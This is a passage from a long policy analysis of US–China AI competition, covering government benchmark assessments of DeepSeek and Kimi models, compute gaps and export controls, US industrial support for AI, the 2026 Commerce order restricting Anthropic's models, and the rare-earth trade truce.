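where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of five fields.

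V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | doctoral-level science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
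| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairs to real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (mostly secret) | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 Pro is close to GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests but far behind on the two tests whose tasks developers could not easily have seen. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. CAISI's figure is probably more accurate, because public questions can end up in training data and developers choose which results to advertise. The centre also fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

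CAISI, however, is a US government agency in the same department that enforces the export controls. Its overall score also depends on how it weights each subject. Hacking counts for a fifth of the total, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

High scores on easy tests can make models look closer than they are. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scores 90% and makes two and a half times as many mistakes as a model that scores 96%. This is a reason for caution about the 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reported in April.

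The government results for Kimi K3 cover only cyber skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

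The institutes called these results preliminary and did not estimate an overall lag in months. For the tests, they switched off the safeguards that stop the American models from helping hackers, while K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The study therefore compares what the models can do without the American safeguards. An ordinary attacker would still face those safeguards, and might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

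In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills, down from six to ten months in 2025. But it warned that the estimate did not show whether open-weight models would match the latest jump, which came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3's scores suggest that they had not matched it by July.

### What the tests leave out

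Public comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use or test. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. But if American companies delay more releases for safety reasons, the gap between public models will shrink while the real gap stays the same or grows.

Adoption is another measure of who leads, and China can come out ahead on it. K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Many customers will accept a model that is a few months old if it is cheap and they can run it themselves. This may help explain why *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with the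 G7 and its partners in AI models but finds the G7 side dominant in chips and cloud computing.

A lead in chips does not prevent Chinese models from spreading. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (2026) that it helps them, because the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform. CAISI itself ran V4 Pro on rented H200s and B200s. Export controls restrict who gets the chips, but an American or European company may use its own chips to run a Chinese model.

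Adoption is hard to measure. Download figures include copies that nobody uses and miss copies that companies share internally. Revenue understates the use of open-weight models because anyone can run them without paying the developer.

### The compute gap

The compute gap is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Rhodium Group divides the computing power of chips installed in the United States by the computing power available to Chinese firms anywhere in the world. This method leaves out American companies' data centres abroad, so the ratio may understate the American lead.

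David Feith writes in a paper on the Hudson Institute's website that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. These figures compare single chips, so estimating the gap in total computing power also requires the number of chips on each side.

The models are only a few months apart despite a sixfold gap in compute. If compute doubled every year, a country with a sixth of the leader's compute would be about two and a half years behind. The lag is shorter partly because a follower can put a larger share of its chips into one big training run, while the leader uses many of its own to serve customers and try out ideas that fail. The follower can also read what others have published, and perhaps train on their models' output. Each further improvement from scaling also requires multiplying the compute, so six times the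 compute does not produce a model six times as good.

The compute gap is therefore a poor predictor of which country has the best model on a given day, but a better guide to how many users a country's companies can serve, how many experiments they can run, and how many AI agents they can keep working at once.

### Why the present gap does not measure the controls

Measuring what export controls achieve would require comparing today's China with one that could buy any chip and one that could get no restricted chips. Only today's China can be observed, and its companies have had plenty of American hardware, both smuggled and rented. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials were still mapping the legal rentals in August 2026, after the release of K3 had drawn attention to them. K3 is weak evidence that controls fail, because nobody had tried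 to control rentals, one of the main ways for its developer to get chips.

American companies would probably have more chips than Chinese companies even without export controls. The 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in a year, Caixin Global reports. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes controls as one half of a strategy and building more compute in the United States and with its partners as the other. The compute gap reflects both. If American companies had built half as many data centres, a sixfold gap would be threefold under the same controls.

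Talent works in China's favour. *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, repeats Jensen Huang's statement that half of the world's AI researchers are in China. Huang wants to sell chips there and his figure is rough, but chip controls do not restrict researchers. Distillation may also have helped Chinese companies, although Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own new architecture.

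The size of the gap between American and Chinese models does not show whether export controls work, because many other causes affect it. Controls could be effective even if the gap is small, since talent and copying may have made up for the missing chips, and useless even if it is large, since money may explain it. The November 2026 rule will not provide a clean test either, because it limited renting and also tightened chip sales to five countries and Chinese designers' access to foreign factories. American companies have been strengthening their defences against distillation at about the same time. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* relayed Mozilla's estimate of a four-month lag. In November the same site warned that the lag might reach nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, blamed export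 controls, China's still-maturing chips and the crackdown on distillation together. If Chinese models do fall further behind in 2027, people will disagree about which of these caused it.

### The case that controls work

DeepSeek has called access to chips its biggest bottleneck, and by November 2026 mainland buyers were paying three times the previous year's price for H200 servers. These prices are better evidence of a shortage than any complaint, but American export controls do not explain all of it, because Beijing was also keeping H200s out by then.

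Supporters of the controls can also point to China's slower flagship releases. According to 佘, Chinese companies released only smaller "Flash" models, built for speed and low cost, from late July until K3.1 Pro in late October. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several flagship models in that period. 佘 describes Chinese developers as short of both compute and money, which is consistent with China having to ration its largest training runs.

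Three months is a short time to judge by, and other explanations also fit. Anthropic had just strengthened its defences against distillation, so sceptics in China took the lull as a sign that Chinese developers had depended on the technique. K3.1 Pro then came out despite those defences.

A more serious reply is that the lag has not grown as supporters of the controls expected. In January 2025, Bresnick thought the controls would need another year or two to have a serious effect. Nearly two years later, by most measures, the Chinese lag is at or below its long-run average of seven months.

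Supporters of the controls have two reasonable answers to this. They say that Chinese companies could still get restricted chips, so the prediction has not had a fair test. They also argue that the lag in published models was always the wrong measure. If AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces the next systems, a company with several times the compute can run several times as many of them, and its advantage may not appear in public tests until late. Feith makes the related point that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale. These answers don't prove that the controls work, but they show why a lag of a few months doesn't settle the question.

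### The case that they backfire

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, concedes that the controls gained time, but argues that Chinese companies learned to make progress with less hardware because of them, and that they encouraged a separate industry that the United States cannot influence. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounted in February 2025 that the argument about efficiency became popular with R1.

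Kimi K3 is a newer example. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in memory, in the KV cache. Moonshot says K3's design shrinks this cache by up to 75%, according to Cross, so the same memory could hold up to four times as much text. Fast memory is the hardest component for Chinese chipmakers to obtain, so the saving is especially useful to them.

But as with R1, American companies can copy the method and use it on many more chips. It is also doubtful that the controls led to the method, because any company that handles long documents for millions of customers wants to save memory, with or without a shortage. Efficiency gains would show that the controls backfired only if the controls caused them and American companies could not copy them. There is little evidence that the controls caused them, and open-weight releases make them easier to copy.

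The argument that the controls help Huawei is stronger. Because of them, Chinese customers spend money and engineering time on Huawei's chips and software. This changes little in the short run, since Huawei cannot fill the orders it already has. Over five or ten years, though, assured demand makes it easier to finance chip factories and memory plants. Much of the dispute depends on how much faster these plants will grow because of American controls rather than Beijing's own wish for independence.

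Critics also object to the cost of export controls. American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, cites compliance costs, lost market share for American firms, and business lost to companies in allied countries with looser rules. Jensen Huang and others add that sales would keep China dependent on American chips and give Washington leverage. The controls do lose American firms revenue, but the leverage is less certain, because a supplier has leverage only if it might cut off a customer that can't tolerate going without. Beijing held back H200s while its own companies were short of chips, which suggests that China can tolerate going without them.

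Part of the disagreement is about what would count as success. Asia Society notes that advocates of tighter controls accept mounting economic costs for the sake of future military balance, while opponents complain that nobody has defined or measured the gains in security. The opponents have a point, because without a target for the gap, people can cite a seven-month lag as proof either that the controls worked or that they failed.

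### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's report of 2 December 2026 compares two futures for American policy. In the transactional one, President Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through big American cloud providers. In the enforcement one, the administration and Congress stop smuggling, enforce the limits on renting and withdraw the H200 licences. The figures show how many times as much compute the United States would have:

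| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Without enforcement, the gap in 2027 is 6 times, so even the transactional policy starts with a slightly larger gap. This is probably because Rhodium treats stopping smuggling and unregulated renting as a precondition for either policy, so Chinese companies would lose that access before they gained much through official channels.

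It is easier to see what drives the results for 2030 if one turns the ratios into shares. A gap of 17 times means that Chinese companies have about 6% of the American total. Five times means 20%, and three times means 33%. If the American total is the same in every case, then:

- with slow Chinese production, the transactional policy adds 20 − 6 = 14 percentage points
- with fast production, it adds 33 − 20 = 13 points
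- under enforcement, fast production adds 20 − 6 = 14 points
- under the transactional policy, fast production adds 33 − 20 = 13 points

By 2030, access to American chips and success in their own factories would thus each give Chinese companies about a seventh of the American total. Limits on chipmaking machines, which affect the factories directly, could therefore matter as much by then as limits on chips. The drop from 17 to 5 looks large because Chinese companies start from very little in the enforcement scenario, so any new supply changes the ratio a lot.

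The table treats American policy and Chinese production as independent. Critics of the controls believe instead that enforcement would speed up Chinese production and sales would slow it down. If they are completely right, enforcement leads to fast production and the transactional policy leads to slow production, and the gap in 2030 is fivefold under both. Enforcement would still give the United States a much bigger lead in 2027. If production depends mainly on machines and memory that Beijing is already doing its best to obtain, enforcement gives the United States a much bigger lead in both years.

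So on compute alone, the critics' argument shows only that a transactional policy would do as well as enforcement. Their case for preferring it has to rest on revenue, leverage, the danger of Chinese retaliation or something else, such as the years after 2030, when a Chinese industry that had developed under enforcement might keep growing faster.

The exact numbers are uncertain because they depend on estimates of smuggled and rented chips that nobody can check, and on how much American companies go on building. The definition also causes a problem in the transactional scenario, because chips that a Chinese company rents in a Virginia data centre, for example, could count both as part of the American total and as compute available to China.

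How much the 2027 figures matter depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In its full form, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium thinks this is not yet possible but may be near. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls expect it within months and believe that whoever achieves it first could gain a decisive lead, so the difference between 7 and 12 times in 2027 matters most to them. Huang and others regard it as another step in AI's normal development, so they can give more weight to sales and to the position in 2030.

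Rhodium thinks Washington is more likely to muddle along between the two policies than to commit to either. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House to prevent a commitment. American policy in early December 2026 already fit that description. BIS was limiting how much compute Chinese companies could rent abroad, while its rules still let suppliers apply to sell them H200s in China.

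## How does Washington support American AI companies in the name of competition?

Besides limiting what China can buy, the US government helps American companies build faster by offering quicker permits, federal land and tax breaks. It also helps them sell abroad. Companies and their investors finance the data centres, and the government pays for little itself. Most of the public money goes to chip factories. Officials justify much of this support by citing competition with China, and companies use the same argument to resist rules on themselves and to ask for rules on their rivals. In June 2026 the government also used this argument against an American company, when it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models for 18 days.

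### The Action Plan

The administration's main policy document is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. It opens with a statement by Trump that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative, because America's competitors are racing to exploit the same technologies. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House saw a race "primarily with China" and believed that leaving commercial developers alone was the best way to win it.

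The plan deals with China most directly in its sections on other countries, where it recommends stricter enforcement of export controls, resistance to Chinese influence in international standards bodies, and tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. The domestic sections mainly use competition with China as a reason to move quickly. Most of the recommendations needed a later order, an agency decision or an act of Congress, because the plan is neither a law nor a budget. Trump signed three orders on the day it was published, covering data-centre permits, AI exports, and political bias in models the government buys.

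### Who pays for what

| Measure | Sum | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate (2025) | $500 billion over four years | private companies; an announced target |
| Grants for chip factories (2022 law) | $39 billion | taxpayers |
| Intel shares (2025) | $8.9 billion | taxpayers, from money Congress had already voted |
| Tax credit for chip factories | 35% of the investment, with no ceiling | taxpayers, through lower tax receipts |
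| Genesis Mission, first awards (2025) | about $320 million | taxpayers |
| Permits and federal land | no cash | companies pay for construction |

**Stargate** has the largest announced budget of these efforts but the least government involvement. Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies promised to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately. Trump named China as a competitor and offered to speed up construction with emergency declarations, but he offered no money. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, said at the time that the partners did not have the funds, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied. The $500 billion is the amount the companies hoped to raise, so it is not comparable to spending approved by Congress.

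**Permits and land.** Before a federal agency grants a permit, leases land or provides money, it usually has to study the environmental effects, which can take years. Trump's July 2025 order told agencies to exempt more data-centre projects from these studies. The order covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power (enough for roughly 67,000 H100 chips), along with their power plants and transmission lines. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private companies to build on.

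Biden had also offered federal land for data centres in his last week in office, with conditions about clean electricity that Trump dropped. Access to federal land helps AI companies, but the benefit is limited because most data centres stand on private land and many delays depend on decisions by state regulators, local councils and power companies.

**Intel and the chip subsidies.** The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories. Companies that accept a grant may not significantly expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with $5.7 billion in grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips.

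The deal therefore added nothing to public spending. Intel gave up shares for grant money it had expected to get free, and in return the government dropped most of the conditions on the grants. The government also received the right to buy another 5% of Intel cheaply if the company gives up majority ownership of its factories. Officials say the deal is strategic because Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and Intel is the only American company trying to make chips as advanced as TSMC's. R&D World reported that in June 2026 Trump suggested extending the idea to AI developers, telling reporters that his team would "look into" a public ownership stake.

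In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% of the investment. A company that builds a $10 billion factory now gets a $3.5 billion credit, $1 billion more than before. Congress also let companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the first year. A company that buys $1 billion of AI chips can cut that year's tax bill by up to $210 million, at the 21% corporate rate. Without the change, it would spread the same deductions over about six years, so the government is in effect giving it an interest-free loan. These tax breaks may well be worth more to the big AI companies than any programme with AI in its name. They are open to all qualifying companies and have no fixed budget.

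In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Energy Department and its national laboratories to work with companies and universities on AI for science (Beaumont, 2025). Reuters' *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data* (2025) describes a single platform on which researchers would train models on the government's scientific data and AI agents would test hypotheses. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to speed AI-driven research* (2025) presents the mission as part of the race to stay ahead of China and reports that Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or about $30 billion in today's money, which is around a hundred times the first Genesis awards.

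The government is also a customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

This support is small compared with private spending. In a single year, investors put about seven times the value of the entire chip grant fund into American AI companies. A cancelled grant would hurt a chip factory far more than an AI developer, which depends on electricity, chips and investor confidence.

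### Selling American AI to allies

The second July 2025 order created the American AI Exports Program. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care and farming. Groups of companies propose packages, the Commerce Department selects some, and federal lenders can then support the sales with loans and guarantees. One stated aim of the order is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries".

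Washington wants foreign customers to get used to American systems as well as buy American hardware. A health ministry that trains its staff on an American cloud service will find it expensive to move to Huawei's later. Packages that include American models as well as chips also give customers an alternative to running Chinese models on those chips, though they can still download Kimi or DeepSeek afterwards.

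The packages must also comply with export controls, including the November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. Washington is especially wary of exports to some of the countries that American companies most want as customers.

Pax Silica deals with the supplies that American companies need. The State Department launched this grouping in December 2025 to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. Members promise to reduce their dependence on suppliers that might exploit it to coerce them. China is the obvious example, since it refines most of the world's rare earths and restricted their export during the 2025 trade dispute.

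The Pax Silica declaration is not binding and comes with no common fund. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, took part in the launch but did not sign. So far, Pax Silica is mainly a forum where Washington can arrange separate deals. It is too early to tell whether these deals will produce mines and refineries that private investors would not have built without them.

### Eighteen days without Fable

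By 2026 the hands-off policy was under strain because the best American models had become good at hacking. According to R&D World, Trump dropped a planned order in May after Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks argued that government review would slow American companies in their competition with China. The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made review voluntary. Developers may give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

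Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its models Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had held back Mythos, which could find unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. On 9 June it had released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against such use. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models.

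Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a jailbreak that got around Fable's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and other companies had warned officials about the danger.

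Anthropic objected that the technique found only a few minor flaws, all of them already known. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the order.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS demand a licence by letter when goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The law firm found a factual basis for fearing that this might happen, but no precedent for responding with a requirement that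 covered every foreigner worldwide. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS's website still carried opinions to the contrary. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, raised questions from Congress about what the new use of these powers meant for other AI companies.

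On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls entirely. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The review framework was still formally voluntary, but developers had now seen that displeasing officials might lead to controls.

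A reasonable defence of the order is that if a model can find dangerous flaws, giving it first to the people who run power grids and banks lets them repair their systems before attackers get it. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, said the limits were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

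But the order applied to Britain as much as to China. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that allies lost cyber capabilities they had been using. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring allies from American models. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over military use of its models. No public evidence settles the motive, but the order's quick withdrawal suggests that officials wanted Anthropic's cooperation more than a lasting ban.

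### The AI Force

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in frontier development, and Altman and Musk supported him. Trump answered on 19 September by announcing an "AI Force". He promised to "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth and to look for "BAD" through the existing courts, according to The News International's *Trump’s ‘AI force’ and ‘AI Czar’ roles explained* (2026). CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026) reports that he also dismissed as a hoax the fear that a superintelligence could threaten human existence.

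The Super Intelligence Force launched on 4 October, days after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the words "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three deputies are the Pentagon's technology chief, the head of the government's personnel office and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The Force must plan for AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture" (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*). Its first report is due by early February 2027. Clayton has rejected a slowdown, saying that "the risk of not being first is high".

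For now, the Super Intelligence Force is mostly a committee. It has no legal powers or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and Ferguson is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it is supposed to work with. Putting the head of the intelligence services in charge does show that the White House now sees AI more as a security matter than it did in 2025, when its AI adviser was Sacks, a venture capitalist.

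### One argument, opposite requests

OpenAI cited competition with China to argue for looser rules in its March 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan. It asked Washington to shield AI companies from state laws and protect their freedom to train on copyrighted material. If Chinese developers could use any data while American ones faced restrictions, it wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". At the time, the New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI, which they accused of copying their work.

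Trump took up the argument against state AI laws in November 2025, warning that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us". In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The argument does not always persuade lawmakers. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Other companies had a simpler reason to favour the race, because it could increase their sales. The chip designer Arm welcomed faster data-centre construction and the export programme in a reaction to the Action Plan collected by the American Presidency Project. Both policies would increase sales of chips based on Arm's designs. Nvidia argues for keeping China dependent on American chips, which would also benefit Nvidia because it sells them.

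Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion. In July 2026 its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said the United States led by six to nine months and would lead by 12 to 18 if Chinese companies had not trained on American models' output (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The company wants tighter chip controls, which would also benefit it commercially because Chinese models compete with its own at much lower prices and Chinese buyers compete with it for chips.

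Anthropic also supports a law that would let the government block unsafe models, including its own. Sacks calls this an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but small ones cannot. So each company uses its view of China to recommend something that would help its business, which is a reason to check its arguments but does not make them false.

### How good is the China argument?

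People without shares in AI companies also believe the US needs to compete with China in AI. Both parties in Congress support controls on chips, and Biden and Trump both offered federal land for data centres. Some companies have also given up revenue over this belief. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which one of its executives said would cost it in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

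The argument starts from the size of the American lead. If China is about seven months behind, a rule that delays every American model by one month gives up a seventh of that lead. The lead matters because the newest models can find flaws that older ones miss, and whichever government has them first can repair its own systems or attack someone else's. Delaying American models would not keep such tools from criminals either. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology writes in *Dark models* (2026) that hackers increasingly use Chinese models, which are cheap and have weaker safeguards. And if recursive self-improvement is near, a delay now would do more harm than the same delay later.

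This case is strongest for electricity and construction, where quicker permits ease a limit on how much compute a country can run. Stargate's target was 10 gigawatts, while China installed more than 300 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025. Panels produce only a fraction of their capacity on average, but China can still add power much faster than American developers can.

The competition argument is weaker for copyright. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books and remained a leading AI developer. The argument is weaker still for laws that require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Complying takes staff time but hardly any chips or electricity, and Chinese developers face rules too. They must register public chatbots with the government and show that the answers meet its standards on political content.

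The administration does not treat every month as decisive either. It kept the most capable public American model offline for 18 days over a jailbreak, and since January 2026 it has been willing to license sales of H200 chips to Chinese companies. The June order can be defended as a security measure. In a race measured in months, the chip sales make sense only if the leverage they give Washington outweighs the computing power China gains.

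## How do the two governments put pressure on each other's companies?

Both governments apply most of their pressure openly, through licences, investigations and blacklists. China's strongest tool is its control of rare earths. In 2025 China held up supplies to foreign factories, and Washington later suspended one of its export rules as part of a truce. Both sides have extended the truce from November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Covert pressure has been much weaker. OpenAI found that accounts probably run by a Chinese contractor had posted against American data centres, but hardly anyone reacted. There is no public case of either government harassing the staff of the other country's AI companies.

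### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and chipmaking machines. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, go into high-performance magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

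Export licensing can hurt buyers without a ban, because officials decide how quickly to answer applications. In May 2025 China exported about three quarters fewer rare-earth magnets than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. The shortage hit car companies first, but it also gave Beijing leverage over AI policy. When Washington agreed in July to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chips again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on magnets.

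In October 2025 China widened its rare-earth controls and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). For the first time, the rules also covered goods made in other countries. A foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export certain magnets and other listed products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. This is China's version of the American foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would also have reviewed case by case any rare earths meant for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses.

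### The truce, and what happened when it ran out

China announced these controls ten days after BIS published its affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule adds up the shares of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a supplier and another owns 20%, the supplier falls under the restrictions even though BIS has never named it. The rule would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries, and exporters would have had to work out who owned them.

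Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, then met Xi in South Korea on 30 October. Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year and Beijing suspended its October controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described a larger concession, in which China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths. According to Fortune (2025), China was to do this by issuing general licences for the benefit of American users. But the April licensing system, which had caused the shortages, is still in force.

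The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the affiliates rule but set it to return on 10 November 2026 unless the bureau acted again (Federal Register, 2025). Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027, and on 9 November China extended its own suspensions by the same two months. China has also suspended extra tariffs, port fees and restrictions on 27 American organisations, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Eleven of these organisations are on China's "unreliable entity list", which bars listed companies from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

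| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | in force |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls (October 2025) | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese restrictions on 27 American organisations (April 2025) | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
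| US affiliates rule | suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US chip controls and existing Entity List | in force, outside the truce |

The truce has not stopped new American controls on chips. BIS announced its limits on remote access six days after the extension, and they took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and warm words but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips. On 24 November, Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers use, rather than let the ban return. It kept a separate ban on selling American military users goods with both civilian and military uses, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (Global Times, 2026).

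So far both governments seem to prefer keeping the truce to punishing each other for violating its spirit. But two months is very short for a company planning its supplies, and either government can bring its controls back by doing nothing.

### China's pressure on American companies

China's antitrust case against Nvidia stems from the company's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli company whose technology lets thousands of processors work together. China's market regulator approved the deal in 2020 with seven conditions, two of them secret. One public condition required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms, but in 2022 the US government barred it from selling them its best chips.

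China opened an investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the US imposed new limits on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the conditions on which China had approved its purchase of Mellanox. Nvidia says the findings concern its compliance with US export controls (Stan, 2026, *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval*). If so, Nvidia could have satisfied the regulator only by breaking American law.

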